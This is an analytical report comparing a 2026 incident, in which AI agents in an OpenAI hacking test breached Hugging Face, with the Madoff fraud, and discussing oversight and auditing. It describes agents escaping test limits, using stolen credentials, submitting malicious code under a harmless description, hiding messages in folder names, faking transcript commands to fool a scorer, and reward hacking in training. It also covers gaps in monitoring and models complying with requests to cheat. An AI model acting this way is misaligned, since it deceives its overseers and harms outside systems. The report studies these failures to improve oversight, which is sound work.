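| 5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |

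OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out and another way to leave messages, this time in folder names. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the missed signals, and OpenAI accepted that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But the team in May and the responders on 27 June had known about the board. JPMorgan had the same problem in 2008, when its London office's warning about Madoff never reached New York.

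Profit explains little of this. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and stopping one test for a few days would have cost little. Habit is a more likely cause. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, so an agent going out of bounds in a hacking test may not have seemed worth stopping the test for. JPMorgan's investigators closed the alert on Madoff's $757 million day for much the same reason.

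OpenAI found something closer to a profit motive in the way it had trained the prototype. Models learn from rewards for successful results. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and got the reward. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs behind the incident. This could happen without anyone avoiding a question, because the reward went to a correct answer and nobody at the time was checking how the agent had found it.

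The breach also bears on METR's argument from June, which counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring as a reason for confidence. OpenAI later explained that it had monitored research runs much less than its staff's use of coding agents. It says the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR was apparently right that the agents' misbehavior was easy to recognize in their written reasoning, but OpenAI was not reading that reasoning while these tests ran.

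### An investigation that relied on a participant

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at its offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the 1,300 or so transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model.

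METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the model that summarized the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read them. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot.

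Feeder funds made a similar mistake when they compared BLMIS's trade confirmations with BLMIS's statements, but METR, unlike the funds, told its readers about the weakness. Another difference is that Madoff wrote his own records, while the agents seem to have tampered only marginally with theirs. METR found no case in which an agent had successfully edited or deleted its transcript afterwards, though it could not rule this out.

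The terms of the investigation are a bigger problem. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, though METR says that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note in the text. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, how good the safeguards were, and OpenAI's own investigation. Most of what is known about who noticed what before the breach therefore comes from OpenAI, although several of its researchers also told METR that models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

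METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It also admitted that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but it was weighing the same risk as a manager who thinks a hard question might end the account.

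### Decisions that cost OpenAI money

OpenAI's behavior after the breach is the best evidence against the analogy. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. In August it delayed Astra, its next major model, while it reviewed its safety practices.

OpenAI went further in September, after it had begun to release Astra. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports a broader training pause covering its most capable models. The company then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It had a lot to lose by waiting. Its revenue was clearly rising fast, although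 the figure in another Axios report, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), comes from unnamed sources.

The July decisions are weaker evidence than the September ones. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI acted, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before any customer had used it. No feeder fund manager in the Madoff cases is known to have given up income over a doubt that only he knew about.

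The decision was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for Fairfield Greenwich. OpenAI still had an earlier Astra to sell, so it gave up only the extra revenue from the new version. Carelessness had also become riskier by then, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the breach and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents. This suggests that developers ask more questions when a bad answer would lose them only one product and not asking could lose them more.

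### Experiments on handing the task to a machine

Customers may also prefer not to know how an AI system gets its results. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

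| Who reports, and how participants give instructions | What a cheat has to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant reports | Type a false number | 95% |
| Program, with a rule for each roll | Write down the false numbers | About 75% |
| Program, trained on one of three sets of examples | Pick a dishonest set | About 50% |
| Program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Turn the dial | About 15% |

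The figures were almost the same in two experiments with 597 and 801 people. The researchers think that a vague instruction, such as a dial setting, lets people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. Merkin probably saw a similar appeal in vagueness when he told people not to ask so many questions about how Madoff made his money.

Some results do not fit this explanation. In the second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected more of them to do so when the instructions were vaguer, but about half delegated regardless of the method. The researchers also did not expect honesty to fall when people had to write explicit rules, which offered no cover, but it did.

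Of 390 people who wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and participants asked machines for no more of it than they asked of people. But the AI models complied more often than human agents did. Asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In a second game about declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two games, even though they lost money by refusing. These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

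In a further experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This experiment comes closest to choosing a fund manager by his track record, but participants could see the dishonesty and could gain at most 25 cents from it. Delegation does not always do harm. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* covers games in which participants could secretly hand their decisions to a language model. They often did, but payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a person (0.71 versus 0.69 on the study's index).

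### Where the comparison fails

Madoff's profits did not exist, but an AI company's customers pay for something that mostly works. They can see whether a program written by a model runs, and a disappointed customer can stop paying without taking anyone else's money. A developer can be overoptimistic about its product for years without running anything like a Ponzi scheme.

Customers can also check much of an AI system's output. Madoff refused to let another firm hold his clients' shares, whereas anyone with an account can test a released model, compare it with a rival's and publish the result. But in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating improved the kind of score that a buyer would look at, which limits this advantage. Checking works best when the answer can be verified directly, as a proof can, and less well when customers cannot judge the answer themselves, which is often why they are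 using the system.

Intent is much less clear with AI systems than with Madoff, who knew there were no trades. GPT-4o's flattery resulted from a change in training, and no one has identified a plan behind it. The Hugging Face agents are a harder case because they wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, but OpenAI found little sign that they were also trying to fool people. OpenAI could read the agents' recorded reasoning, which nobody could do with Madoff's private reasoning. That advantage will last only as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives the behavior. METR praised OpenAI for not penalizing models for what they write in their reasoning, because penalties would teach them to hide it.

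The developer also controls the system. Fairfield Greenwich could not have made Madoff honest, so for its partners, learning the truth meant losing their fees for good. OpenAI can retrain a faulty model and sell the corrected one a few months later, so it has much less to lose by asking a hard question, unless rivals take its customers in the meantime.

### Who could act as custodian

A fund's custodian holds the fund's shares. The closest equivalent at an AI company is the record of what a system did, including its commands, network traffic and written reasoning. Somebody has to hold this record where the system cannot alter it. To protect the public, that person must also be able to describe it without the company's permission.

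OpenAI's new procedures partly meet the need for a record beyond the system's reach. The company is adding several independent monitors to its research network, and staff must now pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default after a serious alert. Experiments on strategic ignorance suggest that this change matters, since people avoid information most when doing so requires no action. But OpenAI's own employees still decide whether the activity continues.

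Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access to its processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. This would be far better access than METR had at OpenAI, where it could request data but not look for it in the company's systems.

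Outsiders have been willing to disagree in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI-driven research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Among other things, METR thought that a survey of how staff used the models had too few respondents to show much. But Anthropic will choose its evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave. Citco, a well-known firm with a contract, had doubts about Madoff but stayed on as custodian for higher fees. The evaluators will be more useful if they can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes and must explain why if they leave early.

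Access alone might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's leaders had full access and still did not hear about the message board. METR has proposed that companies log every incident of this kind and have the most serious ones investigated further, ideally by independent researchers. A log would have put the sightings of May, June and early July in one place before OpenAI restarted its tests.

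The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a separate accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and its value will depend on what the companies hire the auditors to do. KPMG twice listed embezzlement as a risk at BLMIS but did not test for it either time, because HSBC had hired it to review procedures. An auditor with similar instructions could confirm that an AI company has an alert system without looking at what the staff did on 27 June.
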